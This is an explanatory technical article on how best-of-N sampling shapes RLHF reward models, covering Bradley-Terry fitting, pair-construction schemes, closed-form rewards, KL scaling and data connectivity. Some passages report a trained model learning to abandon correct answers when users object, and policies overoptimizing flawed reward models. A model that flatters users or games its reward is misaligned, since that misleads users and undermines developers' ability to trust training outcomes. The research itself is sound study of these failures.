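# Best-of-N Preference Data and Distribution Shift in Reward Modelling for RLHF

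## How does RLHF learn a reward from pairs, and how are the pairs chosen?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about its responses. Most people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, so the method begins with comparisons. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score any response, and the language model is then trained to write responses that score highly.

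A common way to get comparisons is to sample N responses to a prompt, keep the best one, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. Researchers call the result best-of-N preference data. This method affects which scores the reward model learns. It also means that the reward model learns from the responses of a particular language model, which writes differently after some training. Distribution shift is the difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it later scores. Much of the research on the subject is motivated by the practical concern that the reward model may not rank responses correctly after the shift.

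### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three stages. Most later pipelines keep these stages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, collected demonstrations of good answers for some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced the starting model. From this point on, researchers call the model being trained the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

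For the next step, reward modelling, contractors ranked four to nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and OpenAI used all of them. When the team shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each response appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch fixed this. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of predicting the next word.

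To get from pairs to numbers, nearly everyone relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how preferences arise. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of zero people split evenly; at 0.8 about 69% prefer the better response, and at 3.4 about 97% do. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded preferences most likely, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

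loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by a margin of 3.4 adds about 0.03 to the loss, while one that it ranks the wrong way round by 0.8 adds 1.17. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards in a pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairs can only identify relative rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. A score of 2 on one prompt therefore cannot be usefully compared with a score of 1 on another.

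In the third stage, policy optimization, the policy writes responses to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual objective is to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. If every response the policy writes has become e times as likely (about 2.7 times), the divergence is one nat. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

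Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers. If the penalty is too weak, training can lead to overoptimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The InstructGPT team allowed for repeating the second and third stages with new comparisons from the current policy, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models, so the reward model was trained on rather little of the kind of text the trained policy would write.

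Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which lets developers train the policy on the pairs without fitting a separate reward model. For the policy that is optimal under this objective, the reward r(x, y) equals β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the extra term and leaves a loss written in the policy's own probabilities.

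### Four ways to make a pair

Take the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" and five invented responses, with true rewards that no real pipeline would get to see.

| Response | What it contains | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | A clear, correct account of how air scatters blue light | 2.0 |
| B | The same account, spread over five paragraphs | 1.2 |
| C | "Because of scattering", and nothing more | 0.5 |
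| D | A fluent but false story about reflected oceans | −0.3 |
| E | An answer to a different question | −1.4 |

The common schemes draw quite different pairs from these five responses. The last row is for the case where a large model wrote A, B and D and a small model wrote C and E.

| Scheme | Possible pairs | Average margin | Responses to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random samples | Any of the ten | 1.66 | 2 |
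| Best versus random | A with B, C, D or E | 2.00 | 5 |
| Best versus worst | A with E | 3.40 | 5 |
| Large model versus small model | A, B or D with C or E | 1.42 | 0 |

**Two random samples** is the textbook case, in which the starting model answers twice and a person picks the better answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that best-versus-random and best-versus-worst both reduce to this case when N = 2. It also gives the standard definitions of the next two schemes and calls the source of the N candidates the base distribution.

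*Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe, built its preference data from **best-versus-random** pairs. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen response, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected response. The base distribution is a blend of responses from many models, including some from the Tülu starting model.

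**Best versus worst** uses the same ratings to pair the top response with the bottom one. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses from the starting model and had an existing preference model run a tournament to find the top and bottom ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, adopted this scheme after a better judge and stronger response generators failed to improve on the older recipe's data (55.4 against 55.5, averaged over nine benchmarks). The team guessed that every response had become good, so the pairs had little contrast. Always including responses from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the worst response instead of a random lower-rated one raised it to 57.4. These results are for DPO on one 7B development model, and the last gain is about one point, so they are suggestive at most about reward models.

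**Responses from different models** can be paired without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposed taking the chosen response from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model, on the assumption that the larger model's response is usually better. This saved the roughly $10,000 that GPT-4o's ratings had cost in the Tülu 3 recipe. In the sky example, the method would order five of the six possible pairs correctly and get one wrong, D over C. Olmo 3's developers used the idea with the 32B and 0.6B versions of Qwen3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counts 125,000 such pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, and another 125,000 based on GPT-4.1's judgements of responses from a pool of 23 models.

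Two models differ in more than quality, and the policy can learn any of these differences, including unwanted ones. Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The larger Qwen3 model did this 22.5 times as often as the smaller. DPO on the two-model pairs raised the rate in a 7B Olmo model from about 12% to 35%, and with the labels reversed the rate fell to 0.6%. The researchers found no overt example of the behaviour in the preference data.

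*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took the opposite approach for part of its reward model's training set of 82,000 pairs. It paired bad responses from the stronger model with good ones from the weaker, for instance by giving the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt, so that the responses would be harder to tell apart. With such pairs, the reward model also can't reliably pick the better response by recognizing the stronger model's style.

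### Selection as the label, and selection before the label

"Best-of-N data collection" refers to two different procedures, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In the first, picking the best response also labels the pair. The selector, which may be a person, a reward model or an LLM judge, picks a winner, and the dataset records it as preferred without anyone reviewing the pair again. Tülu 3 and West-of-N both work this way. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline of this kind, which scores sampled responses to writing prompts with an in-house reward model and assembles them into pairs.

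In the second procedure, the selector only chooses which responses to compare, and a human or a judge then labels the pair. An early example is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which a preference model picked the best of a set of samples, usually 16, and crowdworkers chose between that response and another. This produced 52,000 helpfulness comparisons. The response that the preference model picked could lose, and presumably often did.

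More recent methods also mostly choose pairs before labelling them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, select pairs from a large pool of generated responses, because human labels cost more than generating text. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collect answers from 30 models, use a reward model with uncertainty estimates to select one pair per prompt, and have an LLM judge compare the two answers.

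A bad selector affects the procedures differently. Suppose the selector overrates length and ranks B, the five-paragraph answer, first. If selection is the label, one in four best-versus-random pairs will wrongly record B as better than A, and the reward model will train on that error. If people label the pair afresh, about 69 in 100 will still prefer A, because the selector's mistake affects only which pair they see.

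When many people label A against B, the reward model can learn the size of the gap from how their labels split, such as 69–31. A perfect selector prefers A every time, so its choices carry no information about the size of the gap, and the size of the learned reward depends instead on N and the base distribution. Fresh human labels are noisy, however. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

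Some developers mix the two. For the vision data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared responses from two models drawn from a pool that Meta updated weekly. Meta also generated many responses, kept the best for training, and reused the others as rejected responses without new labels.

### Best-of-N for answering users

Best-of-N also refers to a way of answering prompts in which the system generates N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes this as an inference-time method because it doesn't change the generating model's weights. Every answer requires N generations. When developers use best-of-N to collect data, they generate the extra responses once, and training on the resulting pairs then changes a model's weights.

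Pukdee and colleagues review theoretical work in which the win rate of best-of-N answers increases with N, and experiments in which too large an N makes the answers worse because the search finds flaws in the reward model. These findings are about using best-of-N to answer prompts, and neither establishes what a reward model learns from best-of-N pairs.

Best-of-N answering is still a convenient way to test a reward model. In the experiments in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two strong open reward models then compared each pick with a random choice from the same eight. A strong model used this way is called a gold reward model, and it stands in for human judgement so that researchers can measure true quality cheaply.

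### Three tests of a reliable reward

A reward model is reliable if it passes three tests, which are harder to run the closer they come to measuring what developers care about.

Held-out accuracy is how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher on pairs it did not train on. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the excluded group with 69.6%. The labelers disagreed with each other often enough that accuracy could not have been much higher. Accuracy also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. A model that distinguishes the best response from the worst may be useless at distinguishing the best from the second best, and a test set made by the best-versus-worst scheme contains only the easier comparisons.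 In 2022, Anthropic's team found that accuracy dropped when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored well.

During training, the reward model has to correctly rank several responses from the current policy. Researchers call these responses on-policy, and call responses from an earlier version of the policy or another model off-policy. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, a 235B-parameter judge model compares every pair of the policy's responses to each prompt.

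A reward model that does well on stored pairs may still do poorly on responses from the policy being trained. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used an off-the-shelf open reward model and first tested it on the chosen and rejected responses in several public datasets. The average gap between their scores was widest on HelpSteer3. During on-policy training, however, the model had trouble consistently scoring responses to HelpSteer3's broader and more complex instructions, and the final run used prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF instead. Testing a reward model properly on the policy's own responses requires new judgements each time the policy changes, which is why so many experiments rely on a gold reward model.

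A reward model can be judged by whether people, or a trustworthy judge, prefer the answers of the policy trained with it to those of the starting model. Pace and colleagues reported this win rate for policies trained by reinforcement learning, along with accuracy on held-out pairs and the win rate of best-of-64 answers. The best-of-64 win rate is a proxy that takes less compute, but its candidates come from the starting model, so it doesn't measure how well the reward model works after training has changed the policy.

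The third test matters most, but it is also the hardest to interpret because β, the training algorithm and any length penalty all affect the outcome. This is partly why Pukdee and colleagues stop their analysis at the reward model. Passing the third test also does not imply passing the first. Melikidze and colleagues scored both reward models and fine-tuned policies on each dataset they built, and found that pairs from a large and a small Qwen model performed well only for DPO fine-tuning, which uses no separate reward model.

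## What reward does a model learn from best-of-N pairs?

Even when a perfect selector makes every choice, the sampling procedure determines the size of the reward gaps the model learns between responses. In idealized cases, a short formula gives the learned reward exactly.

### Reading a reward off the dataset

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset and make no assumption about how people choose. Take two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, and look only at the training pairs that contain both. The conditional preference distribution is the share of those pairs in which y is the chosen response:

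ω(y preferred to y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / ( P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) )

Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a training example has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. If 300 pairs have A chosen over B and 100 have B chosen over A, the share with A chosen is 0.75. It makes no difference whether people, an LLM judge or a sampling rule produced the pairs.

Training a reward model amounts to matching these shares. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the shares in the data and the shares the reward model predicts, weighted by how often each pair appears. But a reward function gives each response a single number, so it can't match every set of shares. For example, no three numbers can fit data in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

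The fit is exact when the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other for a given prompt. Suppose the chosen response comes from a distribution p⁺ and the rejected one from a distribution p⁻. Among pairs containing both y and y′, the odds that y is the chosen one are

p⁺(y) p⁻(y′) / ( p⁺(y′) p⁻(y) ) = [ p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) ] ÷ [ p⁺(y′) / p⁻(y′) ]

The right-hand side has one factor for each response. In the Bradley-Terry model the logarithm of the odds is the difference between two rewards, so the learned reward must be

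r(x, y) = log( p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. A response gets a high reward if it turns up as the chosen response much more often than as the rejected one. Nobody has to compare the two responses for this to hold. For pairs made from a large and a small model, for example, the reward is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, which includes their differences in style.

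Independence is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because other sampling processes can produce the same splits. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence as a warning sign, such as when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. Training then finds the reward whose predictions come closest to the data. They tested this on 16 synthetic items by altering the splits so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the best-fitting reward the same. With 131,072 training pairs, the learned reward came close to the best fit in both versions. Its predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points with the original splits and 6.6 with the altered ones.

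### The two closed-form rewards

In their later paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues apply this result to two idealized schemes. Both take the chosen response to be the best of N samples, and assume that the selector never errs and that no two responses tie in quality. The rejected response is a fresh random sample from the base distribution in one scheme and the worst of a separate set of N samples in the other. The chosen and rejected responses are therefore independent, so the log-ratio formula applies.

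The algebra is simplest if no single response has a noticeable probability, which is close to the truth for long answers. Let u be a response's quality quantile, the share of the base distribution's responses to that prompt that are worse. A random response is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. The best of N samples falls below u only if all N do, which happens with probability uᴺ, and differentiating gives a density of N uᴺ⁻¹. By the same argument the worst of N has density N (1 − u)ᴺ⁻¹. The two log ratios are then

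best against an independent random response: r = (N − 1) log u + constant

best against an independent worst-of-N response: r = (N − 1) log( u / (1 − u) ) + constant

We can call the expression in the first line the log-quantile reward and the one in the second line the log-odds reward. With N = 8, the multiplier is 7, and the rewards separate responses as follows.

| Quantiles compared | Gap in log-quantile reward | Gap in log-odds reward |
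|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.67 | 16.8 |

The log-quantile reward separates bad responses from middling ones very strongly but hardly separates good ones from excellent ones. A response at the 10th percentile almost never beats seven others to become the chosen response, so its reward is very low. Responses at the 90th and 99th percentiles both win fairly often, and their rewards differ by only 0.67, which corresponds to a 66% preference for the better one. The log-odds reward separates responses equally strongly at both ends of the scale, because worst-of-N sampling is as selective at the bottom as best-of-N sampling is at the top.

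Both rewards increase with u, so both rank the responses correctly. Pukdee and colleagues also prove this when individual responses have noticeable probabilities. A perfectly trained reward model would therefore pass any test that only involves picking the better of two responses, provided the base distribution can produce both.

However, the learned reward does not preserve the size of the quality differences. Suppose the starting model writes each of the five answers to "Why is the sky blue?" equally often. From A down to E, the true reward gaps between neighbouring answers are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.1. If each pair compares the best of N = 8 responses with an independent random response, the learned gaps are 1.7, 2.2, 3.2 and 5.5. The learned gaps would be the same if A's true reward were 200 instead of 2.

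Learned reward gaps can also mislead when compared across prompts. On an arithmetic question that the starting model gets right half the time, the responses at quantiles 0.4 and 0.6 may be a wrong answer and a right one. On a request for a birthday greeting, they may be two equally pleasant messages. The log-quantile reward puts both pairs 2.8 apart at N = 8, so a policy trained on many prompts would gain as much reward by switching to the higher-ranked greeting as by correcting the arithmetic.

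The flattening at the top matters more as training proceeds. Once the policy's typical response beats 90% of the starting model's, it can gain at most 0.74 more under the log-quantile reward with N = 8. The formula doesn't rank responses that are better than any the starting model can produce, so the reward model has to extrapolate there.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Both rewards contain the factor N − 1, so their scale grows with N. On every prompt, the standard deviation of the log-quantile reward over the starting model's responses is 7 at N = 8 and 63 at N = 64. A ranking test would not detect this change in scale, but it affects policy optimization, which weighs the reward against β times the KL divergence.

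The policy that maximizes that objective is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ). If the candidates came from the starting model, putting the log-quantile reward into this expression gives a density proportional to u to the power (N − 1)/β. This is the distribution of the best of M samples, where

M = 1 + (N − 1) / β

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, found the same correspondence from the other direction. They were training a policy to imitate best-of-N answers with a single sample, and showed that the best-of-N distribution is the optimum for a reward of log u with β = 1/(N − 1). Multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimum unchanged, so best-of-N is also the optimum for the log-quantile reward (N − 1) log u with β = 1.

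Most developers use a smaller β. At β = 0.1, pairs made with N = 2 lead to a policy equivalent to best-of-11, N = 8 leads to best-of-71, and N = 64 leads to best-of-631. The KL divergences from the starting model are about 1.5, 3.3 and 5.4 nats. If a team compared N = 4 with N = 16 at the same β, the penalty would in effect be five times weaker for N = 16, so some of the difference in quality would come from the penalty and not from the data. Dividing the reward by N − 1 removes this confound in the idealized case.

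Sessa and colleagues conjecture that two features of the reward log u make it harder to exploit. The logarithm is steep near zero, so the policy gains more from avoiding bad responses than from finding exceptional ones. The reward also depends only on ranks, so a few extreme scores can't dominate training. The conjecture is plausible when the ranks are correct, but a flawed response that the reward model ranks first still has a quantile near 1.

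The log-odds reward has no upper limit, so the KL-penalized objective may not have an optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the general condition for an optimum, which is that the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses must be finite. A reward with an upper limit always satisfies this condition. In the continuous case, the log-odds reward satisfies it only if β is greater than N − 1, so N = 8 requires β above 7. With N = 8 and β = 0.1, narrowing a policy's output from the top 1% of responses to the top 0.1% increases the penalty by about 0.23 and the reward by about 16. Each further tenfold narrowing increases them by about the same amounts.

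An optimum does exist in practice, because a language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses and a neural network gives each a finite score. But the penalty would do little to stop the policy from concentrating on the highest-scoring responses. This makes the log-odds reward more dangerous than the log-quantile reward if the highest scores contain errors.

### Pairs from a single candidate set

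Real pipelines draw both responses from the same N candidates, so the rejected response is never better than the chosen one. The idealized dataset instead draws the rejected response independently. With N = 8, this ninth sample is better than the best of the first eight one time in nine, but the dataset still records the worse response as preferred. These reversed pairs keep the learned reward finite because they are the only evidence that the better response isn't always preferred.

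Best-versus-random pairs from one candidate set contain no reversals, because the best of eight is better than each of the other seven. For any two responses, the better one is the chosen response in 100% of the pairs that contain both. No finite difference in reward predicts a probability of 100%, so the Bradley-Terry form fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss becomes

average of −log σ( r(better response) − r(worse response) )

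and that best-versus-worst pairs have the same loss, with different weights on the pairs. Every increase in a margin reduces this loss. A reward model with unlimited capacity could take a correct ranking, double all its scores, double them again, and do better each time without ever reaching a minimum. With real pairs, training therefore maximizes margins, and the final scale depends on the network, the regularization and when training stops.

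Researchers have also seen this tendency with ordinary preference data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models whose predicted preference probabilities converge to 1, and proposes a training objective with a KL term that becomes steeper as a prediction nears certainty. This term gives the loss a minimum at finite margins. The modeller's choice of regularizer then sets the reward scale, because error-free pairs contain no information about that scale.

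Pukdee and colleagues connect the real schemes to the idealized ones with two bounds. They assume a convex class of reward functions whose scores never exceed some limit B, and measure the distance between two rewards by the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs. For best-versus-random data, the distance from the idealized reward is at most

c / (N − 1)

and for best-versus-worst data it is at most

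c · ρᴺ, with ρ < 1

where c is a constant that depends on B and may differ between the two. The proofs show that the real and idealized pairs have nearly the same distribution when N is large, and then that similar data give similar rewards. Since the idealized reward ranks everything correctly, the researchers conclude that the real schemes approximately recover the true ranking too.

The bounds support that conclusion in the limit but are very loose at the values of N that developers use. The constant in the proof for best-versus-random data contains a factor that grows roughly exponentially with B. If scores can range from −5 to 5, this factor is about 1.8 million, while the distance can never exceed 400, so the bound gives no information until N is in the thousands. The distribution of best-versus-random pairs is much closer to its idealized counterpart than this bound suggests. In the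 continuous case, the total variation distance between the two is 1/(N + 1), or 11% at N = 8.

For best-versus-worst data, the exponential rate depends on how likely the best and worst responses are. In the proof, ρ is 1 minus the smallest of these probabilities across all prompts. With five equally likely answers, ρ is 0.8, and ρᴺ falls to 0.17 at N = 8 and to less than one in a million at N = 64. If the best answer has a one-in-a-million chance, ρ⁶⁴ is still 0.9999, and any particular long answer is usually far less likely than that. The real and idealized pairs still become more alike as N grows, but in the continuous case the difference shrinks roughly as 1/N.

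The limit B also affects what the real schemes converge to. The gaps in the closed-form rewards grow in proportion to N, so for large enough N they no longer fit between −B and B. The proof compares the best reward functions within the bounded class, which at large N are compressed versions of the closed forms. The closed forms are therefore a good guide to how a reward model will rank responses, but a much weaker guide to the scores it will give them.

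Even the ranking of responses is less reliable at the top quantiles. An average margin error of 0.7 would be too small to reverse responses at quantiles 0.1 and 0.5, where the log-quantile gap is 11.3, but it could reverse responses at 0.9 and 0.99, where the gap is much smaller. With a finite number of pairs, the result also depends on the margins and on connectivity, which is how well the training pairs constrain the comparisons that matter at test time.

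### Fresh labels on selected pairs

The target is different when people label the pairs after selection. If the selector doesn't influence their labels, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some true reward, how often people prefer one response in a pair depends only on the difference in true reward between the two. In Pukdee and colleagues' decomposition of the loss, selection changes only the weight on each pair, which is how often that pair appears.

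A reward model that can represent the true reward will recover it from enough fresh labels, including the size of the differences, whatever the value of N. For example, if two responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.99 differ by 3 in true reward, fresh labels will split about 95–5, and if they differ by 0.2, about 55–45. The log-quantile reward at N = 8 puts them 0.67 apart in both cases. How often each pair appears still matters if the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward, because it will then fit frequent pairs better than rare ones.

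Noise in the selection can have the same effect as fresh labels. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to larger sets, a person picks each candidate with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) uses the model's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the chances of picking two items is the same in every set that contains both. This property lets researchers convert a single choice into pairs, which they call rank-breaking. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024) applies rank-breaking to choosing product assortments. In its example, a win for *a* among *a*, *b* and *c* becomes "*a* over *b*" and "*a* over *c*".

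If a person chose the best of N responses in this way, best-versus-random pairs would fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the true rewards, for any N. A shared candidate set therefore doesn't always break the Bradley-Terry form. The problem arises when the selector also never errs, because every choice then looks equally decisive. Real selectors make systematic errors that the Plackett-Luce model leaves out, so neither extreme describes them fully.

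### The missing zero

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes a reward model's zero level as arbitrary for each prompt, since pairs don't identify the constant c(x). This doesn't matter in policy optimization, because the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. It becomes a problem when a system must decide, for instance, whether to show a single response to a user or pass the question to a person.

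Best-of-N pairs don't show whether the chosen response is acceptable, because every candidate set has a winner. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and all eight responses are correct, while another asks for the source of an invented quotation and all eight responses make one up. Both prompts produce a pair with a "chosen" response. A reward model trained on pairs like the second learns to prefer the most convincing fabrication, and nothing in the data marks it as unacceptable. Some pipelines collect ratings of absolute quality and then discard them. In the Tülu 3 recipe, a pair whose responses GPT-4o rated 5 and 4 is treated the same in training as one whose responses it rated 2 and 1.

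Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option, which lets the labeller reject all the responses on offer. They treat rejection as one more item to choose, with its own prompt-dependent value, and measure every reward relative to it. The probability of choosing response i from a set becomes

exp( R(x, yᵢ) ) / ( 1 + Σⱼ exp( R(x, yⱼ) ) )

where the 1 stands for rejecting everything. R is now the logarithm of the odds of choosing the response over rejecting the whole set. This fixes the constant for each prompt, and a reward of zero marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable. Differences between responses to the same prompt stay as they were, so the ranking is unaffected.

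They tested the method on a small, artificial task. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, to write positive film reviews, and had it continue the openings of negative reviews from the IMDB dataset. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judgement, scoring responses from −1 to 1, with zero as the threshold for acceptability. To simulate a labeller, they added random noise to the scores of two responses and to the outside option of rejecting both, then recorded whichever came out highest. The labels were so noisy that the simulated labeller would reject both responses about 16% of the time even if each had the top score of 1. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

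Knowing where zero lies on the reward scale was not enough to make best-of-N answers safe. Rho and Lee counted false acceptances, where the reward model scored the winning response above zero although it was unacceptable. These rose from 104 with a single sample to 210 with N = 32, even though the average true quality of the answers improved. On a hard prompt, most candidates are bad, and drawing more of them makes it more likely that the reward model will overrate one.

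Their remedy is to raise the threshold as N grows. If F(t) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score below t, the best of N scores below t with probability F(t)ᴺ. They chose t so that this probability equals F(0), the probability that a single response scores below zero. The threshold was 0.26 for four samples, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 responses, stopped if the best one passed the threshold, and otherwise generated 16 more.

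This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63 and barely changed the average quality of the best response (0.466 against 0.486). But recall, the share of acceptable answers that the system approved, fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. The system rejected 548 acceptable answers, up from 74, which is about three more for each additional bad answer it stopped. That trade-off may be acceptable for medical advice, but probably not for film reviews. The simulated labels also matched the reward model's noise assumptions exactly, and sentiment is a much simpler quality than helpfulness or truth, so the results show how the mechanism works more than how well it is likely to perform elsewhere.

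Rho and Lee worked with two random responses per prompt, but a best-of-N pipeline could collect the same information by also asking whether the winner of each candidate set is acceptable. If it isn't, none of the others are either. Developers would then need to keep the sets whose winners are unacceptable. Labellers for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset, could indicate that neither response was valid, but its creators removed those examples before training. In the outside-option model, removing even half of the rejections at random would add 0.69 to every reward, moving some unacceptable responses above zero.

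## How large should N be, and which model should be sampled?

The closed-form rewards describe a reward model trained on unlimited pairs. A developer with only a few thousand pairs also needs to know how quickly training approaches those rewards. In their paper on best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues argue that raising N has two opposing effects. It spreads the target rewards further apart, so an error of a given size is less likely to reverse the ranking of two responses. It also concentrates the pairs on a few comparisons, which leaves less evidence about the others.

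### Margins

When the rejected response is an independent random sample, the margin between two responses in the target reward is

N · log( F(y) / F(y′) ) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

Here F(y) is the share of the base distribution's responses that are no better than y. Once N is large, doubling N roughly doubles every margin.

In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins separately. They spaced the scores of 16 synthetic items evenly, so that no two were very close, without changing the ranking. With few pairs, a small network learned the evenly spaced scores more accurately than the original ones. This advantage shrank as the number of pairs grew, because with enough data the network's errors become too small to reverse the order of even closely scored items.

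### Connectivity

To put a number on connectivity, take two reward functions f and g that the model could learn, and write Δf and Δg for the margins they give a pair. Then

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E_train[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / E_test[ (Δf − Δg)² ]

If this ratio is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree in the test, and the training data provide little basis for choosing between them.

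The pairs form a graph with one point for each response and a line between any two responses that appear together. If the starting model writes each of the five answers to "Why is the sky blue?" equally often, the pairs spread over the graph as follows.

| Share of pairs | N = 2 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best versus random: pairs containing A, the best answer | 40% | 84% | 97% |
| Best versus random: pairs containing C, the middle answer | 40% | 27% | 25% |
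| Best versus worst: A paired with E, the worst answer | 10% | 68% | 94% |
| Best versus worst: pairs containing C | 40% | 3% | 0.06% |

As N grows, the best-versus-random graph becomes a star with A at the centre, and the best-versus-worst graph becomes a single line between A and E. In the star, a model can compare B with C indirectly, through their comparisons with A. The best-versus-worst graph gives no information about B, C or D, so its connectivity is zero if each answer has an independent score.

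If the rejected response is drawn independently and repeated responses are rare, best-of-N pairs keep at least half the connectivity of random pairs at any N. To see this, let h = f − g. For two random responses, the average squared difference in h is twice the variance of h. If the best of N replaces one of them, this average becomes the variance plus the average squared distance between the best response's h and the mean of h, so it is at least half its value for random pairs. Pukdee and colleagues describe connectivity as exponentially small in N. For these pairs, their lower bound does shrink exponentially, but their upper bound includes a term that doesn't depend on N.

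*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) also supports this, treating each comparison as a wire in an electrical network. The error in the estimated difference between two items grows with the square root of the electrical resistance between them, plus a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. In a star, where every comparison includes one central item, the resistance between two outer items is twice what it would be if the same number of comparisons were spread evenly across pairs, so the leading error term is about 1.4 times as large. If only one pair is compared, the remaining items are unconnected, and the resistance between them and any other item is infinite.

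For best-versus-random data, the exponential factor comes from the range of the scores. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proves an error bound proportional to e raised to the difference between the highest and lowest true scores. For 16 equally likely responses under the idealized best-of-N reward, that factor is 31 at N = 2 and about 1.7 billion at N = 8. When one response almost always beats another, one more win gives very little information about how far apart their scores are. Both results give every item its own score, whereas a language model can use what it learns about one response to score similar ones, so real reward models need far less data than these bounds suggest.

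Adding comparisons can only improve Yang and Ma's bound. Comparing A with E therefore does no harm in itself, but in a fixed budget it replaces a comparison that would have given information about B or C.

Connectivity also reflects how closely the training data resembles the test data. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

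| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
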